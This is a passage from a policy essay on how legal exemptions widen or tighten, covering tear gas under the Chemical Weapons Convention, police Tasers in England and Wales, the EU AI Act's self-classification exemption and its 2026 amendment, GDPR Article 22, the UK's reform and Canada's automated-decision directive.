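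A reviewer can also examine a target profile before anyone fires the weapon, whereas lethality depends on range, dose and the health of the person hit. This advantage is limited because a software update can change the profile quickly, but the reviewer at least knows what to look for.

If states copied the ICRC's draft ban unchanged into the September text, it would not cover a drone that could only stun people. This gap is probably unintended. The ban prohibits certain "LAWS" (*lethal* autonomous weapon systems), and the ICRC wrote it in August, before the main sentence of the definition mentioned loss of life. The other half of the proposal, a limit to military objectives by nature, was in earlier drafts but not in the July 2026 draft.

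### Tear gas in war and at home

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains a much older exemption for milder weapons. Its parties may not use riot-control agents such as tear gas "as a method of warfare", but their police may use the same agents. The treaty defines these agents by their effects, which are rapid irritation or physical disablement that disappears soon after exposure ends.

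This looks backwards if only the severity of the harm counts. One reason for the rule is that soldiers who see a cloud of gas cannot immediately tell tear gas from nerve agent, and may retaliate with something worse. Another is that an army can use a mild chemical to make its other weapons deadlier, as the United States did in Vietnam.

The American use of CS, a type of tear gas, became public in March 1965. Officials presented it as a humane option for riot-like situations where guerrillas had mixed with civilians, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not expect it to be used in ordinary military operations. But troops were soon using it in such operations to drive people out of tunnels and bunkers, sometimes into gunfire or bombing, and the military bought thousands of tonnes of it. This is widening by coverage, because the uses of CS multiplied although the chemical had not become more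 dangerous.

Britain widened its exemption by reinterpreting a treaty. In 1930 it interpreted the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans poison gas in war, as covering tear gas. In 1970, after police had used CS tear gas in Northern Ireland, the government announced that the Protocol did not cover CS because it was much less harmful than the older gases.

Most other states were moving the opposite way. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, for a resolution that read the Protocol as covering all toxic chemicals used in war. In 1975 President Ford renounced US first use of riot-control agents in war, except to save lives in defensive situations such as rescuing downed aircrew. Even those uses required the president's advance approval.

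The Chemical Weapons Convention further tightened the rule for war, but it was a compromise. Negotiators did not define "method of warfare", which left the United States room to keep Ford's exceptions. They also did not define "law enforcement". The treaty permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control", as long as the types and quantities suit the purpose. Because of the word "including", a government could argue that its police may use chemicals much stronger than tear gas.

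### The Moscow theatre siege

In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. After three days, Russian security forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol into the building and stormed it. About 130 hostages died, roughly 15% of the total, most of them from the effects of the gas and the poor medical response. British government scientists later found traces of carfentanil and remifentanil, two powerful opioids, in samples from survivors.

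The militants had explosives and might have killed everyone. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas, but found that Russia had violated the right to life by planning the rescue inadequately and failing to investigate properly. The deaths still show that "incapacitating" is an unreliable category. A dose that puts one person to sleep can stop another from breathing, especially if that person is slumped in a theatre seat with nobody to clear the airway.

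Russia had in effect raised the exemption's severity threshold without any change to the treaty's text. It had used a far more dangerous class of chemical as law enforcement, and no other party invoked the treaty's procedure for challenging this.

The treaty's members took nineteen years to tighten the rule. In December 2021 they decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia voted against the decision. It does not cover tear gas or the same drugs delivered by dart, but it does close the law-enforcement exemption for aerosols like the one Russia used in Moscow.

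In November 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning tear gas in war, confirmed that a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a type of tear gas. It did not say who was responsible, though Ukraine and the United States have accused Russia of using riot-control agents to force soldiers into the open. If they are right, Russia has used the same tactic that was used in Vietnam, decades after states agreed to ban it.

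In Vietnam and Moscow, this exemption widened through use, quickly and without a vote. It tightened mostly through formal decisions, which came years later and depended on many governments agreeing. Two episodes do not establish a general rule, but they are a reason to check how officials use an exemption as well as whether anyone has amended it.

### Police stun weapons in England and Wales

Official counts of use exist for Tasers, which fire electrified darts that make muscles seize up, but not for the chemical cases. Most police in England and Wales do not carry guns. In 2003 the government began a trial of Tasers as an alternative to shooting someone. It involved firearms officers in five police forces, who could use Tasers only in operations where commanders had already authorised guns.

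From 2004, firearms officers in all forces could carry Tasers. In 2007 the government let them use Tasers where guns had not been authorised, and began a trial in ten forces with other specially trained officers. In 2008 it allowed every force to give Tasers to such officers. Police chiefs agreed in 2019 that student officers could carry them, and in 2022 the Home Secretary extended permission to special constables, who are part-time volunteers. All these officers still need training and their chief's approval. Nearly every step allowed more officers to carry Tasers, and the 2007 change also relaxed the requirement that guns be authorised first.

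The Home Office figures, which I have rounded here, rose too.

| Period | Recorded uses of stun weapons |
| --- | --- |
| 2010 | 6,600 |
| 2016 | 11,300 |
| Year to March 2018 | 17,000 |
| Year to March 2019 | 23,000 |
| Year to March 2020 | 32,000 |
| Year to March 2021 | 34,000 |

"Use" includes drawing or aiming a Taser, and officers fire in only about one case in ten. The Home Office also changed its method in 2017. Each officer now files a separate report, so two officers who aim at the same man count as two uses. Forces also became better at recording over the next few years. The jump between 2016 and 2018 is therefore partly a result of these changes. The later doubling is harder to explain this way, although better recording probably accounts for some of it.

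Tasers can have replaced guns in only a small share of the cases where they were used. Police in England and Wales fired guns at people in fewer than 15 incidents a year from 2017 to 2021. Even if Tasers had prevented ten times as many shootings, or 150 a year, this would be less than half a percent of the 34,000 Taser uses. Armed policing did not shrink either, as the number of operations with authorised firearms rose from about 16,000 in the year to March 2017 to about 19,000 three years later, though the terrorist attacks of 2017 may have hidden some replacement of guns by Tasers.

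Tasers more plausibly replace batons, sprays and wrestling. An officer who ends a fight by aiming a Taser may well have spared everyone an injury, but the national figures don't separate such cases from those in which an officer without a Taser would have made no threat. A randomised trial with the City of London Police gives better evidence. Barak Ariel and colleagues (2019) compared shifts on which an officer carried a Taser with shifts on which nobody did, and found that police used force 48% more often on the Taser shifts. Officers fired the weapon only twice during the trial, so most of the increase was in other kinds of force. The trial covered one small force in a financial district, so the result may not hold nationally, but it counts against the idea that a milder weapon simply replaces a harsher one.

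### What changes when a machine selects the target

In all of these cases, people decided whom to gas or stun. The cases are still relevant to how governments would treat an autonomous weapon classed as mild, because people would make that classification too. The medical uncertainty would also remain, since the drug that killed hostages in Moscow would have been no safer if software had released it.

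The police figures don't show how often an autonomous stun weapon would use force. A police officer carries one Taser, has to write a report after using it, and can go to prison for misusing it. A department could run the same software on fifty drones, and each additional use might burden the department very little, so there is reason to expect more force than those figures show. But a designer could also restrict the drones to a few narrow situations and log everything they do. The City of London result may not apply to drones at all if it came from how officers and the public react to a visible weapon on someone's belt.

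The nearest real proposal was a remotely operated stun drone, which Axon, the company that makes the Taser, announced in June 2022 as a way to stop school shootings. Most of Axon's AI ethics board resigned, and the company paused the project within days. The September definition would not have covered the drone even in wartime, because a human would have chosen the target. If a later version chose its own targets, its coverage would depend on whether a Taser counts as capable of killing.

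## Letting providers decide what is low-risk: the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, relies on providers to classify their own systems, even in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing. The US military services also classify their own weapons, but under the AI Act the provider is usually a private firm with a product to sell.

### The tiers

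The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, describes the law's four levels of risk. A few practices, such as social scoring, are illegal. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible, among other duties. Providers of some less risky systems only have to follow transparency rules, such as telling users that a chatbot is a machine. Most AI faces no special duties.

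A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product that an outside body must check, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only systems listed in Annex III can use Article 6(3), the exemption that providers apply to their own systems.

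The Act does not apply to AI that is sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This exclusion applies regardless of how severe the potential harm is, so it covers both an autonomous drone and an army's translation software. But because it is limited to exclusive use, a firm that sells the same face-recognition system to an army and a police force has to comply with the Act for the police version.

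### The four conditions

The exemption in Article 6(3) covers Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. A provider can claim it if the system meets any one of four conditions. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

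| Condition | Exempt | Still high-risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow procedural task | Files visa documents in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Labels the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improves finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed decision | Proposes a substantially different decision |
| Detects patterns in past decisions | Compares officials' completed benefit checks with earlier ones, for a person to review | Infers criteria from old decisions and proposes a new assessment |
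| Preparatory task | Gives an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommends how to decide the case |

The conditions are based on a system's role in a decision, which they use as a proxy for harm. The Commission reads them as requiring no further test of how dangerous the system is, so a system that meets one condition may count as safe even though "certain risks might remain". However, the Commission wants people to read the conditions narrowly and to remember that the system must not materially influence the outcome.

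The proxy can fail. A CV converter doesn't evaluate anyone, but if it drops the line with an applicant's degree, the applicant may miss out on the job and never learn why. One such mistake is minor compared with a biased ranking, but the same converter may process a million CVs.

Under the AI Act, a human in the loop does not exempt a system, though it can under the US weapons directive. Software that scores job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision. The Commission reasons that human involvement does not change the software's purpose. Such involvement matters only as evidence that the software's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work.

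This exemption allows little machine discretion compared with the others. A radar jammer without an operator picks its own targets, whereas a program that sorts school applications by year group makes no disputable choices. The exemption matters more if providers interpret words like "preparatory" broadly enough to cover software that does make such choices.

### Profiling always counts as high-risk

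An Annex III system that profiles people can't be exempted under Article 6(3), even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. The Act takes this definition from EU data protection law, which also limits decisions that software makes alone.

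Whether processing counts as profiling therefore depends more on its purpose than on the data. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but it becomes profiling if the aim is to predict how they will behave. A customs system that rates a shipment's risk from its route and container number does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

The rule also protects people who are less obviously at risk, such as recruiters. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to check whether recruiters are departing from company policy. The system stays high-risk, even though it seems to fit the exemption for detecting patterns in decisions, because it profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics. A similar audit of anonymised past decisions is exempt.

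### A hiring tool, feature by feature

Imagine a start-up that sells a hiring tool to employers and adds one feature a year.

In the first year, the start-up's tool converts CVs to a common format and stores them in a database that recruiters can search. The Commission's draft exempts an almost identical product, but treats a tool as high-risk if it takes a recruiter's criteria, searches a CV database and generates a shortlist. The start-up's exemption may therefore depend on how its search works. A search that lists every CV containing the word "forklift" in alphabetical order is probably fine, but one that puts the twenty "best matches" at the top is arguably generating a shortlist.

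In the second year, the tool starts to flag gaps. If it returns a form because the applicant left a field blank, it resembles a checker for incomplete forms that the Commission would exempt. But if it flags fourteen months without a job as an issue for the recruiter, it probably no longer qualifies for the exemption, because the gap matters only for what it might suggest about the person, and evaluating a person is profiling.

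The draft does not settle this case. It mentions alerts about unexplained employment gaps only as one output of a high-risk background-check tool that also uses information such as credit data and online activity. The start-up could argue that subtracting one date from another does not evaluate anyone. That argument would be more convincing if the tool only listed the dates than if it highlighted the gap in red.

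In the third year, the tool ranks applicants, which makes it clearly high-risk. Ranking people by suitability is one of the main uses that Annex III is meant to cover, and the tool isn't exempt just because the recruiter can ignore the ranking.

Adding the ranking feature also costs the CV converter its exemption, because the Commission treats components that work together for a high-risk purpose as a single system. The start-up can't avoid this by selling the features as three modules. A converter keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed the ranking. The Commission applies the same principle to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions. The outcome is less clear when an employer buys the converter from one company and the ranker from another, since the providers may not know about each other's products.

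An employer could also paste the CVs into a general chatbot instead of using the start-up. If the chatbot's maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the chatbot screening applicants. If the maker does exclude them clearly and consistently, an employer that sets the chatbot up to rank people can legally become the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

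### Who checks the provider

Before selling a system or putting it into service, a provider that uses Article 6(3) must register the system and write an assessment. The assessment must describe the system's purpose, the Annex III use it falls under, the condition it meets, and why it does no profiling.

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can ask for the document at any time. Under Article 80 they can also evaluate the system, reclassify it as high-risk and order the provider to comply. They can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

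There are good reasons to let providers assess the risk first. They know what their software does, and a regulator would need a lot of staff to approve every CV converter in advance. The obvious problem is that providers can save money by classifying a high-risk system as low-risk. Suppose that meeting the high-risk duties costs €150,000, and that a provider caught dodging them pays this plus a fine of €1 million. On money alone, dodging is cheaper if the chance of getting caught is below about 13% (150,000 divided by 1,150,000). Many firms would comply anyway, but the ones that regulators worry about may well make this calculation.

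A public register raises the chance that a wrongly claimed exemption will be caught, because rivals, journalists and rejected applicants can see who has claimed one. But a provider may conclude that its system falls outside Annex III altogether, and then it has nothing to document or register. A provider that wants to avoid public scrutiny therefore has a reason to classify its system as outside Annex III rather than as exempt. For example, the Commission puts software that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements outside Annex III. Software that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications can be inside Annex III but exempt, so only the writing tool would have to appear in the register.

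The Commission can change the conditions for exemption through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. It may add or modify conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some Annex III systems that do not meet the current conditions pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if such evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain protection. No change may lower the Act's overall level of protection.

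A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission could therefore add a fifth condition without a vote in either institution. The ban on lowering protection does limit the Commission, but a challenger would have to prove in court that "overall" protection had fallen, which sounds hard when the change is one more exemption for supposedly harmless software.

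### How the exemption got into the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such exemption. Any system with a use on the Annex III list was high-risk, which was simple but covered some trivial software. In December 2022 the Council proposed to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed to treat listed systems as high-risk only if they posed a significant risk. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify a regulator, which could object within three months.

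Negotiators then replaced both ideas with a list of conditions that providers would apply themselves. More than a hundred civil society groups had already asked them to return to the original approach. In October 2023, Euractiv reported that the Parliament's legal service had criticised the conditions, saying they conflicted with the Act's aim of addressing significant risks and created legal uncertainty.

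The final deal in December 2023 kept the conditions. It also included the profiling rule and the duty to register, which answer part of the criticism. The profiling rule covers many of the most worrying systems, whichever condition their providers claim to meet. But the legal service's point about risk seems right, since the Commission accepts that a system can meet a condition and still pose some risk. The uncertainty also remains, as the gap-flagging feature shows.

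Article 6(3) exempts more AI systems from the high-risk rules than the 2021 proposal would have. The Parliament's version would also have exempted more systems, but with stronger proof, because providers would have had to notify a regulator of each claim that a system was low-risk, and the regulator would have had a deadline for objecting.

### The 2026 amendment

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, amended the Act before most of its high-risk rules had started to apply. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply.

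**Registration.** The Commission originally planned to abolish registration for systems that use Article 6(3). Authorities could still have asked providers for their written reasoning, but *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a paper by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, points out that they might not have known whom to ask. The EU's data protection authorities had also warned, in a joint opinion in January, that the change would reduce accountability and tempt providers to claim the exemption without good grounds.

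The adopted text keeps registration but deletes two items from the public entry: the summary of why the system is not high-risk and the list of countries where it is available. Readers can still see which condition the provider relies on. Recital 22 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes registration as "crucial" for public accountability and justifies the deletions as a way to reduce costs.

Deleting the summary seems to save providers very little, because they must still write out their reasons and could have taken the few sentences needed from that document. But an outsider who reads "preparatory task" in the register can no longer find out what the provider means by it. The change therefore widens discretion by reducing what outsiders can see, though much less than the Commission wanted.

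The duties for high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The case for waiting is fairly strong. Technical standards are supposed to show providers how to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development. National authorities were late as well. A small company that had to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what some of the rules meant in practice.

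EDRi replies that the answer to late guidance was to supply it. It also points out that systems already on the market when the duties begin do not have to meet them until their design changes significantly, which may matter more than the 16-month delay itself. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, and a provider with a risky product has a reason to release it before they begin. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For much private software, the delay works as an exemption based on date of sale, not severity.

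The lack of standards is also a weaker argument against registration than against the heavier duties, because a provider doesn't need a technical standard to write down why its CV converter is harmless.

**Products and machinery.** The amendment makes it harder for AI in a product to count as a safety component. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This extends self-classification to products, because the provider defines the purpose that determines whether software has a safety function. EDRi fears that companies will describe systems that affect workers as mere optimisation tools. The exception for dangerous failures should cover a robot arm that could crush someone, but it may not cover software that sets an exhausting pace of work.

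Machinery has also moved out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into its own sector's rules, which are supposed to add equivalent requirements later. Until they do, the exemptions are wider because they cover more systems.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if making such material is the system's purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks it by using a system to make such material.

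Even the ban on intimate images has a small severity threshold. Brightening an existing image or changing its background does not break the ban, as long as the edit exposes no more of the person and does not change the sexual activity shown.

The new bans tighten the Act by extending what it covers. EDRi accepts that the harms are real but objects that lawmakers rushed the bans through an amendment about simplification, when the Act already had a process for reviewing its list of banned practices. That objection is to the method, and the bans may still be good. But they don't offset the changes to Article 6(3), because the provider of a tool that makes fake nude images would never have registered it as a preparatory task.

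The Commission's AI Office now enforces the Act for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If OpenAI built a hiring assistant on its own model, the AI Office would decide whether OpenAI had classified it correctly. If a start-up built the same assistant on OpenAI's model, a national authority would decide. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines, and it must publish its decisions on non-compliance. These powers don't change which systems count as high-risk, but they could make it riskier for the largest companies to falsely claim that a system is low-risk.

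### The Commission's guidelines

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 6 by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date, and according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026), the lag was a key factor in speeding up the amendment. More than 110 businesses in the EU joined the lobbying for a two-year pause. The Commission therefore helped cause the uncertainty that it then cited as a reason to delay the law.

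The draft guidelines appeared on 19 May, and consultation closed on 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but none had appeared by early December. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They will still matter, because authorities will probably start from them and a provider that disagrees will need good, documented reasons.

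The draft mostly tightens the Article 6(3) exemption. Under it, a provider cannot exempt a system by splitting a product into harmless-looking modules or just by adding a human reviewer. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the draft's reading of the product route as expansive and expects it to cover substantially more systems. Companies had two months to argue for a looser text, so the final version may differ.

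| Change | Direction | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 6(3) added to the 2021 proposal | Wider | Coverage |
| Reasons and countries removed from the register | Wider | Visibility |
| High-risk duties delayed | Wider, permanently for some systems | Coverage |
| Fewer safety components | Wider | Coverage |
| Machinery moved to its own rules | Wider for now | Coverage |
| Two new bans | Tighter | Coverage |
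| Draft guidelines on Article 6(3) | Tighter if adopted | Coverage and proof |

### How reliably providers classify

No useful figures exist yet on how many systems claim the exemption. Article 6(3) does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, so providers have had no need to claim it.

The older estimates are mostly of historical interest. Before the Act, the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems that companies were using. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide on the other 40%. The study used drafts of the Act, without the final conditions or the Commission's examples, so the unclear share could be much lower now. Specialists did the classifying, so the study also doesn't show whether providers with money at stake would classify their systems correctly.

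The Commission's draft exempts the tool that organises CVs as a "narrow procedural task" but cites the paragraph for preparatory tasks. The tool would be exempt either way, but the slip suggests that the categories are still confusing. A provider that has to choose a condition for the register could easily make the same mistake.

The register should provide better evidence. Providers of most high-risk systems in Annex III must also register, so researchers could calculate what share of registered hiring tools, for example, claim to be exempt. A high share would not prove abuse, since a lot of hiring software only schedules interviews. To measure errors, an authority would have to pick exempt systems at random, read the full assessments and test the software. The Act lets authorities investigate suspect systems but does not require random audits.

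## Limiting automated decisions by their effect on a person

Before the AI Act, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricted what software could decide about people, based on the decision's effect on the person. Canada's federal government instead scores each system on a four-level scale. In German administrative law, severity is largely irrelevant, and the test is whether the official has any choice to make. These three approaches can treat the same €40 fine differently.

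### Legal or similarly significant effects

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. Software can make decisions with smaller effects without human involvement, such as which customers get a shop's discount code, although ordinary data protection rules still apply.

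Above the threshold, software may still decide alone in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A bank can therefore lawfully let software refuse loans, but only in one of these three situations.

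"Legal effects" is an odd measure of severity because it has no minimum. A €40 fine has a legal effect, while an algorithm that lists a self-employed plumber on page nine of a directory probably has none, though it may cost the plumber far more. The plumber would therefore have to show that the effect is "similarly significant". In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities suggested looking at whether the effect lasts and whether it excludes people or discriminates against them. The company applies this test to itself and, unlike a provider that claims the AI Act's Article 6(3) exemption, does not have to enter its conclusion in a public register.

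A company can also avoid Article 22 by involving a person in the decision, though this would not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk tier. According to the same guidelines, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a clerk who approves whatever the system recommends does not count.

### The SCHUFA ruling

Until 2023, a credit agency could argue that it made no decisions itself. The German company SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and banks use them when deciding on loans. The case that led to the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the exact factors and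 their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Software had clearly produced the score by itself. To assess the score's effect on the consumer, the Court relied on the referring German court's finding that the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score is too low.

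Its main argument was that treating the score as only preparation for the bank's decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had not made the decision, and the bank generally could not give one because it did not know how the score worked. Two companies could then escape the rule by splitting one automated process between them.

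The Court also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The word "right" in the article had left room to argue that a company could automate freely until someone objected.

How far the ruling reaches, and therefore what duties SCHUFA has, depends partly on how each lender uses the same score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was not obvious that a score is a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. The Court gave no figure for "strongly". Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another has staff check their payslips and refuses 60. The ruling clearly covers the first case and probably doesn't cover the second, but it is hard to say whether it would cover a bank that refuses 85.

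The Court left the German court to decide whether German law contains a valid exception for credit scoring. The German court had serious doubts, because the national provision regulates the use of scores, not their calculation.

In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court also addressed trade secrets. A company must explain in understandable terms how it used someone's data to reach the result. If it objects that this would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Together the rulings tightened Article 22 considerably without any change to its text.

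### Proposals to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the AI Act amendment with a similar name. The new text would set out when automated decisions are allowed, whereas the current text gives people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026) objected that this abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions. "Forbidden unless A, B or C" and "allowed only if A, B or C" are logically equivalent, but the wording could still matter in doubtful cases because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

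Another part of the proposal would probably change more. On a strict reading of the contract exception, automation is never "necessary" for a loan contract, because a lender can always hire a clerk to assess applications. In an explanation reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the Commission rejects that reading and says a company may automate a decision even if a human could have taken it. This would widen the exception by requiring weaker proof, making it much easier to claim.

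The member states resisted the rewording. Their first compromise text, from February, appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's 21 May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right but seems to keep the easier test for contracts.

The Council agreed its negotiating position in October. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has settled its own position. It is unclear whether the easier contract test survived in the October text. Article 22 applies unchanged for now.

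### The UK's change of rule

After leaving the EU, the UK kept Article 22 in almost the same words, then replaced it through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which took full effect on 5 February 2026.

| | Old UK rule | New UK rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significant decision by software alone, no sensitive data | Forbidden unless necessary for a contract, required or authorised by law, or explicitly consented to | Allowed on almost any lawful ground for using personal data |
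| The same decision using sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions | Still forbidden, with narrow exceptions |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to comment, a right to contest | The same, plus information about the decision |
| "Similarly significant" | Left to courts and the regulator to interpret | Ministers can also define it by regulation |

The lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation still can't let software make a significant decision alone if it relies on the Act's new "recognised legitimate interests" as its lawful ground. These interests include preventing crime and responding to emergencies.

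A letting agent might use software that rejects would-be tenants based on their income and rental history. Under the old rule, the agent had to show that automation was necessary for the tenancy contract, find a law that authorised it, or get explicit consent. Now the agent can rely on an ordinary business interest, as long as this does not override the applicant's interests. The agent must tell rejected applicants about the decision and let them comment, contest it and get a human to intervene. These protections are real, but if the review takes a week, someone else may have the flat by then.

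The Act also defines a decision as "solely" automated if it had no meaningful human involvement, and requires organisations to consider how far profiling determined the result. Decisions that a clerk approves without scrutiny should therefore count as solely automated. The intelligence services have a looser test, under which a decision is not entirely automated if a human merely had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as national security or avoiding prejudice to an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

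Ministers may decide by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement and which effects are similarly significant. Both houses of Parliament must approve such regulations, though they can't amend them. A minister could use this power to tighten the rule, for instance by declaring that every automated rejection of a tenant is significant. A minister could also use it to raise the severity threshold for a whole category of decisions without a new Act.

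Successive governments argued that the old article was unclear, and that this uncertainty discouraged organisations from using automation that would save time and money. PPC Land's *UK modernizes data protection with new automated decision framework* similarly says that the Act maintains existing protections and lets organisations work more efficiently. The UK's data protection regulator welcomed the clarification, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, and began consulting on new guidance in March 2026.

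Digital rights campaigners, including the Open Rights Group, replied that the change shifts the burden onto individuals, who must notice a bad decision and then challenge it. They also objected to the ministers' powers. The critics are right that the change removed a substantial protection. The safeguards that apply after a decision remain, but for most data an organisation no longer needs a special reason to leave the decision to software, so software may now make a wider range of decisions.

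In 2021 the government consulted on abolishing Article 22 altogether, as a taskforce had recommended, but dropped the idea after most respondents opposed it.

### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments, not private companies. Before using an automated system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a long online questionnaire, and publish the result. It must update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change.

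Each answer carries points. The risk questions cover the system's data and design, its effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, how long those effects last and whether they are reversible. The tool adds up the risk points and expresses the total as a percentage of the maximum. A separate group of questions covers precautions, such as consulting experts and testing for bias. If a department gets at least 80% of the precaution points, the tool cuts its risk score by 15%. The final percentage determines the level.

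| Level | Score | Typical effect | Can software decide alone? | Outside experts consulted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Up to 25% | Reversible and brief | Yes | None required |
| 2 | 26–50% | Probably reversible, short-term | Yes | At least one |
| 3 | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | No, a person makes the final decision | At least one |
| 4 | 76–100% | Irreversible, permanent | No, a person makes the final decision | At least two |

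The discount for precautions can let software make decisions that would otherwise require an official. A system with a risk score of 56% is at level 3, so an official must make the final decision. Good enough precautions reduce the score by 15%, to 47.6%, which is level 2, and the software can then decide alone. This is defensible if the precautions reduce errors. But a wrong decision still affects the person just as much, and the precautions include paperwork and consultation that may not catch the error.

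Adding up points can also let mild answers outweigh an irreversible effect, a problem Liu and colleagues try to avoid with their scheme. Another weakness is that the whole system gets a single level, even if it handles both trivial and life-changing cases.

The directive is stricter than Article 22 in that it also covers software that only assists an officer who makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore can't avoid the questionnaire by adding a human, and it has less reason to present a cursory approval as a real review.

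Departments score their own systems. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, notes that the employment and transport agencies, Veterans Affairs and the federal police have all done assessments, and that the assessment's designers have revised the criteria and scoring over time. A score from 2019 may therefore not be comparable with a recent one.

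In a published assessment, Canada's immigration department gave a level 2 rating to software that sorts visitor visa applications. In routine cases the software can find an applicant eligible by itself, but it can't refuse anyone, and an officer still checks whether the person is admissible to Canada. Limiting software to favourable decisions is a sensible way to keep harm to applicants low, though applicants it doesn't find eligible may still wait longer or face closer scrutiny.

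There is little evidence on how accurately departments score themselves. They have a reason to aim for level 2, because level 3 means paying an official to make every final decision. A cluster of published scores just below 51% would be suspicious, but it could also mean that departments redesign risky systems to qualify for level 2, which the directive should encourage. Since the answers are public, independent assessors could re-score a sample and compare the results.

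### Germany's rule about discretion

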